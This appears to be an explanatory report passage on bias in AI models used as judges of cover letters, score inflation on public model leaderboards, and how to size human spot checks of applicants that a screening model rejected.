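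Adding capable judges to a panel would not remove a preference they all share. All nine judges in the audit by Pagan and colleagues rewarded letters that closely matched the job advertisement. Showing judges the CV reduced the influence of the writing tool on average, but not for every judge. By one measure, total bias fell from 11.2 to 6.3 for Gemini 3.5 Flash but rose from 10.7 to 14.9 for DeepSeek V3.2. An employer that tested judges on cover letters alone would have rejected Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most neutral judge once it had the CV.

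For rankings, Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. By the earlier calculation, choosing among three versions instead of 27 would cut the inflation from 15 points to 6, or from 28 to 12. A held-out test, which uses questions or votes that played no part in choosing the model, would remove this inflation. But if the new questions come from the same visitors, the test will still reward a model tuned to their tastes. Questions with checkable answers avoid that problem, but few exist for tasks such as giving advice. Keeping test questions secret makes it harder for outsiders to find errors in them.

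Human checks are most useful where mistakes would otherwise stay hidden. An unqualified applicant who passes the screening will probably fail the interview, but nobody meets a qualified applicant whom the model rejected. Suppose a company rejects 1,000 people and has recruiters read a random 100 of those applications. If they find five who deserved an interview, the best estimate is that 50 of the 1,000 did, though anything from about 20 to 110 is plausible. The recruiters should not see the model's scores first, since they might defer to them.
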